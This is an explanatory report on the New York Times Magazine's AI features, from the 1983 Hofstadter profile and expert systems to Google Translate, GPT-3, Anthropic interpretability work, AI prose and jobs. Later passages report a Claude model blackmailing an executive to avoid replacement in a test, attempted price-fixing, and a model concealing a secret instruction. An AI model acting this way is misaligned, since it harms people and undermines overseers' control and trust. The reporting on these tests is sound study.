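# The New York Times Magazine's long-form features on artificial intelligence

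## The magazine and its 1980s reporting on thinking machines

The New York Times Magazine is a weekly magazine included with the Sunday edition of The New York Times. Its first issue appeared on September 6, 1896, the year Adolph Ochs took over the paper. Ochs wanted a serious Sunday magazine, and in the same overhaul he banned fiction, comic strips and gossip columns from the paper. The magazine's circulation was about 1.6 million copies a week in 2006. Jake Silverstein, who came from Texas Monthly, has edited it since 2014.

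The magazine mainly publishes features, which are long reported articles or essays. Feature writers have more time than daily news reporters and far more room, enough to follow a few people around and explain how something works. Features were once less distinct from opinion. Lester Markel, who ran the Sunday paper from the 1920s through the 1950s, encouraged the magazine as a forum for ideas, and it cut back on editorial pieces only after the Times opened an op-ed page in 1970. The magazine has also run fiction, including "The Life and Times of Multivac", an Isaac Asimov story about an imaginary supercomputer. Published on January 5, 1975, it was the first fiction the Times ever commissioned.

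This report relies on outside accounts of the magazine's AI features (their writers' recollections, published responses, the technical papers behind the stories, and studies of news coverage) rather than the features' text, so it is bound to miss some of their detail and emphasis. These accounts contain little about the 1980s and firmly establish only one feature from that decade, the cover story of August 21, 1983, about Douglas Hofstadter, the cognitive scientist who wrote *Gödel, Escher, Bach*.

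### The Hofstadter cover story

The evidence for the story's contents is a few messages in the AIList Digest, an electronic newsletter for AI researchers moderated by Kenneth Laws of SRI International, a research institute in California. Its readers were already arguing about what intelligence is. Spafford (1983), writing from Georgia Tech, had suggested, somewhat sarcastically, that "human" should mean someone who at least tries to overcome prejudice, and wondered whether anyone could program open-mindedness and compassion into a machine. Scott Turner, at Rand, complained that the Turing test, which judges a machine by whether its conversation can pass for a person's, measured only skill at mimicry. He preferred to define intelligence as the ability to achieve goals in a given environment.

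The issue that carried Spafford's message also had two messages about the cover story. One reader found the story worth reading but not technically deep, and noted its report that many AI workers had a low opinion of Hofstadter, whom they saw as a popularizer with no results to support his theories. The other, Alan Glasser of the Livermore laboratory, discussed the article's central idea that intelligence might arise from the interplay of lower levels. Partly in jest, Glasser took this idea to its limit by proposing a program called Genesis, in which small pieces of code would copy themselves around a computer's memory and compete for space and processing time. Occasional copying errors would supply the variation needed for evolution, which might eventually produce artificial intelligence.

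David Rogers gave the fullest reaction, in an issue later that week. The story quoted Allen Newell and Marvin Minsky, two founders of the field. Rogers enjoyed their candor about Hofstadter but thought it showed that AI workers were as closed-minded as other scientists. He understood Hofstadter's basic position to be that real machine intelligence was a long way off. Rogers found this "embarrassingly obvious" and worried that false hopes of quick results would damage public acceptance of AI. He still praised the piece as journalism, calling it "quite a step above the usual articles designed for general consumption".

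Three messages from specialists are limited evidence, but they suggest that the cover story was a profile built around a disagreement among researchers, with an undated forecast. All three readers took it as a piece about the nature of intelligence and the standing of one thinker, and none mentioned any danger from the machines.

### Expert systems and their buyers

Hofstadter was cautious, but companies were starting to spend heavily on expert systems, programs that apply if-then rules taken from human specialists to one narrow subject. Insight's *A Discipline Seeks to Grasp the Fleeting Silicon Logician* (1988) traced the approach to Edward Feigenbaum of Stanford, who had decided that in AI it was "better to be knowledgeable than smart". Programs built on pure reasoning kept getting lost in trivial details. Feigenbaum and Joshua Lederberg instead built Dendral, which eventually analyzed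 complex organic molecules about as well as a good chemist. Edward Shortliffe of Stanford's medical school followed with MYCIN, which advised doctors on choosing antibiotics.

MYCIN used rules of this kind: *if* the organism is gram-positive (it holds a certain laboratory dye), its cells are round, and they grow in chains, *then* there is suggestive evidence, with a strength of 0.7, that it is a streptococcus. The program works backward from the question of which organism is causing the infection. It finds the rules whose "then" part bears on that question, checks their "if" parts against the patient's record, and prompts the doctor for whatever is missing.

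The numbers are certainty factors, rough measures of confidence rather than true probabilities. Suppose the doctor is sure of the first two conditions but only 0.8 confident of the chains. The program multiplies the rule's strength, 0.7, by the confidence in its weakest condition, 0.8, to get 0.56. If a second rule with a strength of 0.4 also points to streptococcus, it adds 0.4 of the remaining distance to 1, which raises the total to 0.56 + 0.4 × (1 − 0.56), or about 0.74. A doctor could follow every step and ask a specialist whether any particular rule was right.

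This became a business because Shortliffe found, as Insight explained, that the program's medical knowledge could be separated from the machinery that reasoned with it. Removing the facts about infections left a "shell" to which others could add their own facts. The Stanford group called theirs EMYCIN, for Empty MYCIN. Time's *Putting Knowledge to Work* dated it to 1977 and credited it with prompting a number of start-ups, led by AI entrepreneurs like Feigenbaum, to build shells for the commercial market.

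Vendors promoted expert systems as a solution to labor problems. George Johnson, reporting on an AI conference in 1984 for the Alicia Patterson Foundation, found a brochure promising relief from the shortage of experts and advertising that expert systems "don't get sick, resign, or take early retirement". IBM, Xerox and other large firms made more modest claims, but their salespeople still reminded Johnson at times of carnival barkers. The Associated Press (1986) reported that Ford had signed a $14 million agreement with two AI companies, Carnegie Group and Inference, for programs to approve credit applications and diagnose brake systems. It also reported that about 600 other firms, many with 10 or 15 people, were developing custom-made "thinking" computers.

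AI conferences quickly grew and attracted people from outside academia. Time's *How to Clone an Expert* compared a Stanford meeting that drew 900 academics with one at UCLA five years later that drew 10,000 people, including military officers, investment bankers and corporate headhunters, and attributed the change to expert systems. Dave Touretzky, who helped organize the 1983 conference of the American Association for Artificial Intelligence, counted about 3,700 people there, including those who came only for tutorials. In the AIList Digest (1983), he attributed the turnout partly to media coverage, along with expert systems and Japan's Fifth Generation project, a government-backed effort to build intelligent computers. It also helped that the conference was in Washington, within easy reach of government employees.

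In the same issue of the AIList Digest, Fernando Pereira of SRI was more pessimistic about the publicity. He wrote that AI's critics might be on the defensive for now because of "media hype", but that they would be back with a long list of unfulfilled promises.

### The 1984 panel on expectations

The association devoted a session to this worry at its 1984 conference in Austin, and *AI Magazine* printed the transcript the following year. In *The Dark Ages of AI*, McDermott, Waldrop and colleagues (1985) debated whether inflated expectations would bring the field down and how much the press was to blame.

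Drew McDermott of Yale opened with a worst case five years in the future. In this scenario, the Pentagon's Strategic Computing program collapses because its autonomous vehicles fail to move. The Fifth Generation project makes no progress, every start-up fails, the big companies lose interest, and researchers hurriedly rename their projects because nobody will fund anything connected with AI. Some people were already calling this an "AI Winter". McDermott thought it unlikely, but wanted the field to discipline itself and educate the public to prevent it.

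Mitch Waldrop, a journalist at *Science*, spoke for the press. He had just spent several days at a seminar where members of the public tried to work out how AI would affect human life. They made almost no distinction between AI and computers in general. They were enthusiastic, especially about education, but their fears struck Waldrop more. They feared that computers would be used for surveillance and control, that people would lose their jobs, and that people would become cogs in a machine nobody could steer. Waldrop thought these fears had some basis, because the researchers in the room were designing vision systems for factory robots, and expert systems would put people out of work "at least temporarily".

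Waldrop attributed the problems with AI coverage to reporters and researchers having different ideas of what the real issues were, rather than to deadlines, lack of space or the appetite for sensational headlines. Reporters wrote about what interested them and their readers, which did not include the latest inference technique. Waldrop asked researchers to decide what a good story about AI would look like, and to "get out in front of this Frankenstein issue" by taking a considered position on jobs, privacy and control. If they had something substantive to offer, reporters would have less need to sensationalize.

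Roger Schank, also of Yale, called the press "completely and utterly irrelevant." He said the public had always assumed that computers could do more than they could, and that what people read in *Time* or *Newsweek* made no difference. He did worry that big companies would staff AI groups with people who had read a book or two, get poor results, and complain to people close to the Secretary of Defense that they had spent millions on AI for nothing. Government money for research would then dry up.

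John McDermott of Carnegie Mellon doubted even this. McDermott argued that a customer who gets a helpful program instead of a miraculous one mostly becomes better informed and has no reason to walk away. But the panel's evidence for helpful programs was not strong. An audience member asked for successful expert systems other than R1, which McDermott had built for Digital Equipment Corporation and which the questioner considered nearly ancient history. McDermott named several, but admitted not knowing how companies other than Digital were using theirs or how much money the systems saved. Another audience member objected that, contrary to McDermott's view, some companies training staff from a book and a tutorial did have high expectations.

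Late in the session someone asked what could be done about sensational articles on machines that think, which seemed likely to feed a boom and bust. Waldrop expected the excitement to fade once reporters found another subject, and was unsure how much it influenced serious decision makers. Schank's view on that point was fairly similar. The complaints were also about coverage in general. Judging by Rogers's reaction, the magazine's Hofstadter story was closer to what the panel wanted than to what it deplored, since it had shown the field's internal doubts to a large public a year earlier.

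### What became of the companies

Much of the bad scenario happened. Phillips (1999), in *If It Works, It's Not AI*, an MIT thesis based on news archives and more than twenty interviews, treated the 1980s AI industry as a bubble and asked why it burst. Founders from universities lacked management experience. Firms could not decide whether they were selling products or consulting. Their software did not fit with customers' existing computers, and many sold tools that customers lacked the expertise to use. Cheaper general-purpose machines overtook specialized AI hardware, and the industry missed the corporate shift to personal computers. Time described a similar mismatch, in which enthusiasts sold flashy systems to other enthusiasts in corporate research divisions, while the companies wanted solutions to business problems.

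Phillips also lists failure to manage the expectations of customers and the press, but most of the other problems on the list would have hurt these firms even without publicity. This fits Schank's account better than the idea that journalists inflated the bubble. The evidence is limited, since Phillips chose the industry partly because so many of its firms had failed, and it is hard to separate the effects of hype from those of bad management in a study of failures.

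Some of the hype started outside journalism. In 1983 Feigenbaum and Pamela McCorduck published *The Fifth Generation*, a book about Japan's challenge to American computing. Phillips judged that Feigenbaum meant to frighten readers into action, and noted that he had co-founded two AI companies, Teknowledge and IntelliCorp. The book helped direct money into AI research, but the fears of Japanese dominance proved unfounded.

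Some of the technology lasted, though often under other names. At the 1984 panel, an audience member from a large company described moving from "expert systems" to "knowledge systems" and trying to drop the term AI. People in the industry later told Phillips that they stopped calling a program AI once it succeeded.

The programs also had a technical limit that better management would not have removed. Insight reported while the business was still going that expert systems had difficulty learning. MYCIN could not use a thousand patient records to find that one of its rules was wrong; a person had to notice the error and rewrite the rule. The main alternative was the neural network, a program of many simple connected units whose connection strengths are set by training on examples. People don't write its rules, so they can't read them afterward as a doctor could read MYCIN's. The magazine's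 best-known AI feature, "The Great A.I. Awakening", is about this technology, which is also the basis of the large language model, a neural network trained on a great deal of text to predict the next piece of text.

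## Reporting on Google Brain and OpenAI

By 2016, neural networks had overtaken hand-written rules in much of AI, and two of the magazine's features described what these networks could do. Lewis-Kraus's *The Great A.I. Awakening* (2016) followed Google Brain, a Google research team, as it rebuilt Google Translate. Steven Johnson's *A.I. Is Mastering Language. Should We Trust What It Says?* (2022) was about GPT-3, a large language model from OpenAI. Both writers made technical claims that outsiders could check.

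### The rebuilding of Google Translate

In the autumn of 2016, a computer scientist at the University of Tokyo tweeted that Google Translate had suddenly become much better at Japanese. Gideon Lewis-Kraus explained in Marketplace's *How Google is making its A.I. smarter* (2016) that Google Brain had spent nine months replacing the system behind Translate, which had half a billion monthly users, without announcing it. Lewis-Kraus wanted to describe how the technology worked and what it could and couldn't do, because so much writing on AI was speculation about superintelligence. One engineer told him that an expert could guess six months or a year ahead, but that an expert's guess about five or ten years out was no better than anyone else's.

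His own record supported this caution. In a June 2015 article for the same magazine, quoted in Poetry Foundation's *Gideon Lewis-Kraus on Machine Translation* (2015), he wrote that the existing statistical method of machine translation "seems likely to remain ascendant", but eighteen months later he was reporting on its replacement.

That older method worked phrase by phrase. The program broke a sentence into short runs of words, looked up likely translations of each in a table compiled from human translations, and searched for the combination and order that read best in the target language. The neural system instead learns the whole task from examples. *Google's Neural Machine Translation System* (Wu, Schuster and colleagues, 2016) describes its three connected parts. An encoder turns each piece of the source sentence into a vector, a list of numbers that also reflects the surrounding words.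 A decoder then writes the translation one piece at a time. Before each piece, an attention network scores every source vector for relevance, converts the scores into weights that add up to 1, and gives the decoder the weighted average of the vectors. If the source is the French sentence "le chat dort" and the decoder is about to write "cat", the weights might be 0.05 for "le", 0.9 for "chat" and 0.05 for "dort".

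The decoder gives every possible next piece a probability, which depends on the source and on what it has written so far. Multiplying these gives the probability of a whole translation. With invented numbers:

P(the cat sleeps | le chat dort) = 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.7 ≈ 0.50

Training adjusts the network's connection strengths so that it assigns a higher probability to translations that people wrote. For one public English–French test, training used 36 million sentence pairs and took about six days on 96 graphics processors. Google's own collections were a hundred to a thousand times larger.

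Neural translation wasn't new in 2016, but it had been slow, poor with rare words, and prone to skipping parts of a sentence. Wu and colleagues handled rare words by splitting them into fragments from a fixed list of 8,000 to 32,000, so that "feud" became "fe" and "ud". The skipping happened partly because a translation's score was the product of its pieces' probabilities, so each extra piece lowered it. Four pieces at 0.5 each score 0.063, while six at 0.6 each score only 0.047, even though each piece is more probable. Google's scoring formula therefore compensates for length and penalizes translations that leave source words without attention. For speed, the team used lower-precision arithmetic on Google's own chips, which translated a test set of about 6,000 sentences in 384 seconds, compared with 1,322 on ordinary processors.

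Some of Lewis-Kraus's explanations match the paper less well. He told Marketplace that the training resembled dropping a person in a foreign country and expecting them to talk, but the system, unlike that person, was given 36 million sentences, each paired with a translation. He also described a 2012 Google Brain experiment in which a network trained on millions of unlabeled YouTube stills had "essentially invented for itself the concept of a cat". The network had certainly picked out a recurring pattern, but it is debatable whether such a pattern is a concept, and readers later argued about much the same question with GPT-3.

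### What the ratings measured

Google asked people fluent in both languages to rate translations from 0 (nonsense) to 6 (perfect). The raters compared the old system, the new one and a human translator on 500 random sentences from Wikipedia and news sites for each of six language directions.

| Direction | Human | Neural | Phrase-based | Improvement reported by Google |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English to Spanish | 5.504 | 5.428 | 4.885 | 87% |
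| English to French | 5.496 | 5.295 | 4.932 | 64% |
| English to Chinese | 4.987 | 4.594 | 4.035 | 58% |
| Spanish to English | 5.372 | 5.187 | 4.872 | 63% |
| French to English | 5.404 | 5.343 | 5.046 | 83% |
| Chinese to English | 4.636 | 4.263 | 3.694 | 60% |

Wu and colleagues summed this up as about 60% fewer translation errors. The percentages are the share of the gap between the old system and the human translators that the new system closed. For English to Spanish, the gain of 0.543 is 87% of the original gap of 0.619. The gap to a perfect score of 6 shrank by 25% to 49%, depending on the direction of translation. Google's comparison with human translators is defensible, since they didn't reach 6 either, but "60% fewer errors" sounds like a count of mistakes, and these were average ratings.

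Translations improved in all six directions. The paper acknowledges that the test sentences were fairly simple and stood alone, that raters didn't always fully understand them, and that the team left longer and harder texts for later work. It also gives reason to be wary of automatic scores. When Google tuned the system on BLEU, a standard measure of overlap with a human translation, the BLEU score rose from 40.35 to 41.16, but the human rating fell from 4.46 to 4.44. Google left this tuning out of the tests in the table.

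Results for six translation directions among four major languages also provide little evidence about the rest of the world's languages. Teach You Backwards' *Qualitative Analysis of Google Translate across 108 Languages* called it a myth that Google had mastered universal translation. It also disputed press reports of better-than-human accuracy and executives' claims of "near-perfect" results for some language pairs.

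### Hofstadter's objection

Douglas Hofstadter, the subject of the magazine's 1983 cover story, tried the new system. The Atlantic published the result, "The Shallowness of Google Translate", on January 30, 2018. *Douglas Hofstadter on the limitations of machine translation* (2018) quotes one of his test passages, which describes a couple who have two of everything: "his car and her car, his towels and her towels". This is hard to translate into French because the word for "his" or "her" agrees with the thing owned, not the owner. "Sa voiture" can mean his car or her car, so a literal translation gives the couple "sa voiture et sa voiture" and loses the distinction. A translator who pictures two people and two cars will notice the problem, and might add "à lui" and "à elle" to tell the owners apart.

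Hofstadter thought that real translation depends on this picture. In a passage reproduced in Paper Republic's *Douglas Hofstadter on Machine Translation*, he describes reading a text until its ideas call up a "halo" of related scenes, and only then looking for what a speaker of the other language would naturally say. In his view, a program that goes directly from words to words skips the essential step, however good its average output. He also would not accept a human tidying up a machine's draft, because, as Visual Thesaurus' *Machine Translation Dreams* quotes him, no serious artist starts from "a kitschy piece of error-ridden bilgewater".

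Replies were mixed. In the blog post *Doug Hofstadter, Flight, and AI* (2018), a longtime admirer agreed that the program usually fell short of good human translators but thought Hofstadter's argument was badly wrong in places. In Language Log's *Don't blame Google Translate*, Victor Mair remarked that Hofstadter was criticizing the program for not translating as well as he himself did. Mair checked the Chinese example by translating it before looking at Hofstadter's version. The example came from a memoir by the playwright Yang Jiang. In *South Study Walking* (2018), Hofstadter described its Chinese as educated and lively but not especially arcane.

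Google's ratings and Hofstadter's tests are compatible. Google sampled ordinary sentences at random, while Hofstadter picked ones that would expose a system with no idea of the scene being described. His examples are good evidence that the 2018 system had no dependable idea of the scene, but much weaker evidence that no neural network could acquire one.

Translation has since become one of many things that general-purpose language models do, and they can work on whole documents, which Google's 2016 tests left out. In a public conversation in May 2025, printed as Freethink's *Google AI exec*, Johnson described loading scans of handwritten French letters to Benjamin Franklin from the 1780s into NotebookLM, a Google research tool. He asked it to put the letters in date order and explain each one in English. It took about ten seconds, with what he called "an incredible level of accuracy". Johnson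 works on NotebookLM and gave no error rates, so the example can't be compared with the 2016 scores, but the task was much broader than translating the single typed sentences used in those tests.

### Johnson and GPT-3

Johnson told the Freethink audience that he had originally pitched the Times a story on OpenAI's organization, which was becoming an unusual mix of nonprofit and business. In October 2021 he got access to GPT-3, which was not yet open to the public, because he felt he should at least know how it worked. He compared the experience to seeing the web for the first time in the early 1990s. OpenAI's structure became one part of a piece of about 10,000 words on how computers were mastering language.

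GPT-3 works much like the decoder in Google Translate, but without a source sentence. It predicts the next word from the words so far. Suppose the training text reads "Ana forgot the cake in the oven, and when she came back the kitchen was full of smoke." Given everything up to "of", the model assigns "guests" a probability of 0.2 and "smoke" only 0.05. The actual word is "smoke", so the training program calculates a penalty of −ln 0.05, or about 3.0, and adjusts the connection strengths slightly to reduce it. If the model later gives "smoke" a probability of 0.6, the penalty is about 0.5. OpenAI trained GPT-3 this way on more than 700 gigabytes of text from the web, as well as many digitized books. To write, GPT-3 picks a likely word, adds it to the text and predicts again.

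Nobody in the dispute over Johnson's feature denied that the program works this way. They disagreed about what a network has to learn to put "smoke" ahead of "guests". It may have learned something about ovens, or only that these words tend to appear together.

Wladawsky-Berger (2022), a blog post on the feature, quotes parts of Johnson's argument. Johnson found it hard to believe that guessing words could produce such lucid and responsive text. He was also struck that GPT-3 had learned to program from the many examples of code with explanations on the web, although OpenAI had not deliberately given it code. Still, he reported both views on whether understanding was emerging in the network and concluded that "no one really knows". He compared GPT-3 to a child prodigy, capable of astonishing inferences but "shockingly clueless about many basic facts".

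Johnson described the argument about trust as the more heated one. A model trained on the open web also learns from the racism, conspiracy theories and bad medical advice it contains, and making models larger didn't fix this. Wladawsky-Berger cites a finding from the 2022 AI Index, an annual survey of the field, that a model with 280 billion parameters (adjustable connection strengths) produced 29% more toxic text when prompted than one with 117 million.

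Johnson told Freethink that the article was the most controversial piece he had ever written and that Twitter was full of people calling him naive. By 2025 he remembered it as arguing that computers were mastering language in "a true, almost innate way" and that dismissing this as hype was the one unforgivable mistake. He was more hesitant in the article's quoted passages, where he wrote that he didn't know whether GPT-3 showed a "glimmer" of general intelligence, only that using it was unlike any of his earlier experiences with a machine.

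### Whether fluent text shows understanding

The phrase Johnson's critics used most, "stochastic parrots", came from a 2021 paper by the linguist Emily Bender, the computer scientist Timnit Gebru and two co-authors. "On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots" argues that a language model combines sequences from the human writing it was trained on, according to how likely they are, without understanding them. In this account, readers supply the meaning because they are used to fluent sentences coming from people. Johnson described this argument in the feature and also quoted the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell, who held that a machine exposed only to language can't acquire the knowledge of the world that language depends on. Bender replied to the feature in "On NYT Magazine: Resist the Urge to be Impressed".

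Bender (2026) keeps to the same position in the encyclopedia article *Artificial Intelligence*. She compares today's systems to ELIZA, a 1966 chatbot that turned "You hate me" into "What makes you think I hate you?" by swapping pronouns and adding stock phrases. ELIZA could keep up a conversation because it played a psychotherapist, a role that requires almost no knowledge of the world. She also objects to inferring abilities from test scores. When testers say a system is reasoning, it may only be modeling which word forms follow which, and she considers claims about its capabilities unsupported without a theory of how it beats chance.

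Others were more willing than Bender to credit the models with understanding or meaning. Mira Murati of OpenAI described asking GPT-3 for a poem about Maxwell's equations in the style of Pablo Neruda, and wrote that it could "grasp aspects of Maxwell's foundational electromagnetic equations" (Murati, 2022). Bender would not accept the word "grasp". In Startwords, the literary scholar Ted Underwood doubted that language models are devoid of meaning but shared some of the parrot paper's other worries, such as how to trace which texts shape a given answer. He has since pointed to a description of AI as a "cultural technology", which passes on patterns of behavior as libraries and the printing press do.

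The models' performance has weakened the charge of hype. In a radio interview about a later article on the AI company Anthropic, Fresh Air's *Do the people building the AI chatbot Claude understand what they've created?* (2026), Lewis-Kraus described an engineer there whose share of hand-written code fell from 100% to zero in six months. But when Anthropic put its model Claude in charge of a small office shop, it accepted discount codes that employees had made up, lost about 17% of its net worth in a day by selling tungsten cubes too cheaply, and insisted that it had signed a contract in person at the Simpsons' home address. A newer model, released in early 2026, did far better in a similar test but also tried to fix prices with competitors.

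Meeting Bender's demand for a theory requires a different kind of evidence from inside the network. Lewis-Kraus watched Joshua Batson, a mathematician at Anthropic, secretly instruct Claude to steer every conversation to bananas and never admit why. Asked about quantum mechanics, Claude compared it to a banana's ripeness, then denied any knowledge of bananas while describing itself as coughing nervously. A tool that reads the network's internal activity found associations with anxiety but also with playful performance, which suggested that Claude was treating the exchange as a game. Jack Lindsey, a neuroscientist at Anthropic, inserted ideas directly into the network. When asked why they had suddenly mentioned cheese, older models looked back over the conversation and made up a reason. Newer models could sometimes vaguely tell that something odd had happened inside them.

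These results are hard to explain if the program only shuffles phrases, since its internal activity tracked the kind of conversation taking place, but they don't require consciousness. As Lewis-Kraus told Fresh Air, Claude only has to be "a very good reader and replicator of genre conventions". That is already more than ELIZA could do. But if understanding means connecting words to experience of the world, as Mitchell's argument implies, then skill with text can't settle the matter, and the two sides are partly arguing about what "understanding" should mean.

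Lewis-Kraus moved toward Johnson's view. He had expected the models to do well at coding, where it is clear whether an answer works, and hoped that more ambiguous work, like poetry, would stay out of reach. He told Fresh Air that he still hoped so but was much less confident.

### What access can and cannot show

Johnson's most important access was to the model, which let him choose his own prompts and be surprised by the answers. Most of his readers couldn't easily repeat the experiment, whereas anyone could type Hofstadter's sentences into Google Translate. Google had also published the translation system's design and ratings three months before Lewis-Kraus's feature appeared, so his account didn't have to depend on what engineers told him.

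Lewis-Kraus's New Yorker article on Anthropic, *What Is Claude?*, gives a fuller picture of a laboratory visit. He reports that eight of the company's ten floors were closed to outsiders and that someone escorted him even to the bathroom. He still learned things a technical paper would leave out. Almost everyone he met thought the whole industry, their own company included, was moving too fast, and some openly wished an outside force would slow it down. But he couldn't learn from visiting the office what customers did with Claude. When The Wall Street Journal reported that the US military had used it in the operation to capture Venezuela's leader, Nicolás Maduro, he could only infer from the coverage that Anthropic had perhaps been surprised too.

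Johnson's feature also led to a job at Google. Two people at Google Labs, the company's unit for experimental products, read it and invited him to help build the research tool he had always wanted. He told Freethink that he had been at Google for about three years by May 2025. The tool became NotebookLM, which answers from documents the user supplies and links to the passages it used, and so partly addresses the problem of trust in his feature's title. A new version came out on June 6, 2024, the date of Every's interview with him, *Is NotebookLM—Google's Research Assistant—the Ultimate Tool for Thought?* (2024). That September, Johnson wrote in his newsletter about its new feature for turning documents into a spoken conversation. An undated speaker biography, ASU+GSV Summit's *Steven Johnson*, gives his title as editorial director of NotebookLM and Google Labs and still lists him as a contributing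 writer at the magazine. The job is a reason to read his later recollections with some care, but not to doubt what he wrote in 2022, because it came after the feature and from a competitor of the company he had covered.

Laboratories also choose which experiments to run and publicize. In one Anthropic experiment, Claude played an email assistant at a fictional company, learned that an executive who planned to replace it was having an affair, and threatened to reveal the affair. Willison (2026) quotes an Anthropic researcher telling Lewis-Kraus that the point was "to have something to describe to policymakers". Skeptics objected that the setup was so like a corporate thriller that Claude had merely played along. To prove this, one pseudonymous skeptic made the scenario more realistic, but found that Claude resorted to blackmail just as often.

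## Features on AI writing and on jobs

Other features begin with people who use AI or work beside it. Several appeared in a June 2025 special issue called "Learning to Live with AI". In *Machine Readable*, a post in his newsletter Adjacent Possible, Steven Johnson welcomed the issue's focus on what AI was already useful for rather than on long-term arguments about job loss and superintelligence.

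### Historians' tools and chatbots' prose

Bill Wasik, the magazine's editorial director, oversaw the issue, according to AI-Curious' *AI's Impact on History Writing and Journalism* (2025). He also wrote its feature on historians, *A.I. Is Poised to Rewrite History. Literally* (2025). His starting point was that historians now have more digitized sources than anyone could read in a lifetime, according to Barford's *Will A.I. Revolutionise How We Write History — or Flatten It?* (2025). AI can search and summarize these sources.

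The feature begins and ends with Johnson using NotebookLM to explore early ideas for a project about the Gold Rush. Johnson, who calls Wasik his long-time editor, helped develop the tool. He was therefore well placed to show what a skilled user can do with it, but he is a poor guide to how often it would mislead an ordinary historian.

AI-generated history also reaches the public without a historian's involvement. In *Generative AI and History in 2025*, Blevins described a video channel that posted 286 AI-generated history videos in seven months, each two to three hours long with tens of thousands of views. A reporter who asks scholars how they use AI will hear little about such videos.

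Sam Kriss's "Why Does A.I. Write Like … That?", from December 2025, is about the prose itself. In Longreads' *Why Does A.I. Write Like That?* (2025), an editor recommending the feature credited Kriss with going beyond pedantic complaints about familiar habits such as the em dash and the "it's not X, it's Y" construction. Kriss remembered an earlier GPT with a "strange, brilliant, impressively deadpan sense of humor", which often broke off midway through an answer and produced something entirely different. The subtitle, as listed in Gwern's *‘AI mode collapse’ directory*, describes the voice chatbots have since developed as distinctive and grating; Kriss didn't object that they sound mechanical. Mode collapse is the tendency of a generative model to settle into a narrow range of outputs.

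An essayist with a good ear can describe a voice, but finding out how far it has spread takes counting.

### Counting excess words

For *Delving into LLM-assisted writing in biomedical publications through excess vocabulary* (2025), Kobak, González-Márquez and colleagues searched 15.1 million abstracts from 2010 to 2024 for words that had suddenly become more common. They borrowed the idea from studies of excess deaths, which compare deaths in a pandemic year with the number expected from earlier years.

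For each word, they took the share of abstracts containing it in 2021 and 2022 and extended the trend to 2024. A word that rose from 10% to 11% of abstracts, for example, should reach 13% in 2024. If it appears in 18%, the excess is 5 percentage points. If a word was becoming less common, they assumed it would stay at its 2022 level, which avoided overstating the excess.

"Delves" appeared 28 times as often as expected, and "potential" appeared in an extra 5.2% of abstracts. In all, 454 words passed the researchers' threshold in 2024, compared with 190 in 2021, at the height of the pandemic's effect on vocabulary. The pandemic words were almost all about subject matter, such as "remdesivir", while the 2024 words were almost all stylistic, and most were verbs. The arrival of ChatGPT in November 2022 would explain this change in a way that a new disease or research topic would not.

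The excess gives a lower bound on AI use. Let *h* be the share of human-written abstracts that contain at least one word from a chosen list, *m* the share among abstracts that went through a language model, and *a* the share of all abstracts that went through one. The observed share, *f*, mixes the two groups:

f = (1 − a) × h + a × m

Rearranging gives:

a = (f − h) / (m − h)

Nobody can observe *m* directly, but it can't be more than 1. The divisor is therefore at most 1, so *a* is at least f − h, the excess. The excess leaves out model-edited abstracts that contain none of the listed words and those whose authors would have used one anyway.

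A list of 291 rarer words gave an excess of 13.6%, and a separate list of ten common ones, including "crucial" and "insights", gave 13.4%. Kobak and colleagues averaged the two and concluded that at least 13.5% of 2024 abstracts had been processed with a language model, which would mean at least 200,000 papers a year. The lower bound was 41% for computation papers from China.

Two of the same researchers have since tried to estimate the true figure in *Most biomedical publications show signs of LLM-assisted writing* (Holzwarth, González-Márquez and Kobak, 2026). They first divided the excess by 1 − *h*, which gives a higher but still safe lower bound. The word "these" appeared in 50% of abstracts in December 2025, against an expected 33%, and dividing the 17-point excess by 0.67 raises the bound to 25%. They then looked for a list of words long enough that nearly every model-edited text would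 contain at least one, so that *m* was close to 1 and the bound was close to the true figure. With this method, they estimated that AI was used in 31% of abstracts in 2024, more than double the earlier bound, and in 68% by December 2025. The December estimate for full papers was 89%.

The 89% includes any paper with signs of AI help somewhere in its main text, even if a model only polished part of it. Among random 255-word passages, 68% of those from discussion sections and 32% of those from methods sections showed such signs. The estimate also extends human vocabulary trends three years past ChatGPT's release, although some people may have picked up words common in chatbot output during that time and others may have started avoiding them. The authors think these effects are small, and their figures broadly agree with surveys of researchers.

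All this supports Kriss's main point, at least in biomedicine, that chatbots have a recognizable style and that it has spread very quickly. Kobak and colleagues counted only words of four or more letters, so they didn't test for em dashes and sentence patterns, the habits people complain about most. Their method also works only on large collections of text, so "delves" in a single abstract doesn't show whether its author used a chatbot.

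Word counts also can't settle whether the style does more harm than good. Holzwarth and colleagues estimated that AI was used in 72% of 2025 papers from countries where most people aren't native English speakers, and in 37% of those from countries where most people are. The style may help researchers who write in a second language, even if it irritates essayists.

### Twenty-two jobs and more than seventy programmers

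The special issue also included *A.I. Might Take Your Job* (Capps, 2025), in which Robert Capps, a former editorial director of *Wired*, proposed 22 jobs that AI could create. AI-Curious' *The New Jobs That AI Might Create* lists his three groups of jobs as trust, integration and taste. One host of TechSupport's *22 Jobs For An AI Future* liked "AI plumber" best.

According to FlexOS, a company blog, Capps interviewed experts including the economist Erik Brynjolfsson, the business professors Ethan Mollick and Rob Seamans, and Aneesh Raman of LinkedIn. Few people yet held the jobs in question, so the experts could offer only informed guesses. FlexOS also quotes Daniel Susskind's remark that before the internet nobody could have imagined people working as search engine optimizers. That is a reason to expect new kinds of work, but also to doubt any particular list of 22. MIT's *Who Will Actually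 Thrive in the Hybrid A.I.-Human Work Force* (2026) notes that the magazine consulted experts again in June 2026, asking a panel of four, including the economist Daron Acemoglu, how job seekers should prepare.

For "Coding After Coders: The End of Computer Programming as We Know It", published in March 2026, Clive Thompson spoke to more than 70 software developers. The Daily's *The Workers Letting A.I. Do Their Jobs* gives the number as about 75 and says they came from big technology companies, small businesses and start-ups. Slashdot's *Will AI Bring 'the End of Computer Programming As We Know It'?* quotes Thompson's conclusion that many in Silicon Valley are "now barely programming". Kent Beck, a veteran programmer, told him that language models had got him going again and that he was finishing more projects than ever.

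Willison (2026), a programmer and blogger whom Thompson interviewed, found the piece accurate and its interviewees generally optimistic. He argued that programmers "have it easy" because an AI agent can run its code to test it, while nobody can automatically check a legal brief for invented cases. Some interviewees also raised the Jevons paradox, in which making something cheaper to produce increases demand so much that total use of it rises. If this applies to software, cheaper code could mean more work for programmers.

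### Output in two studies of programmers

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) examines a software company whose technology chief announced in June 2025 that engineers should double their output with AI within a year. The measure was pull requests, which are proposed code changes that colleagues normally review before they are added to the product. The study covered 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026.

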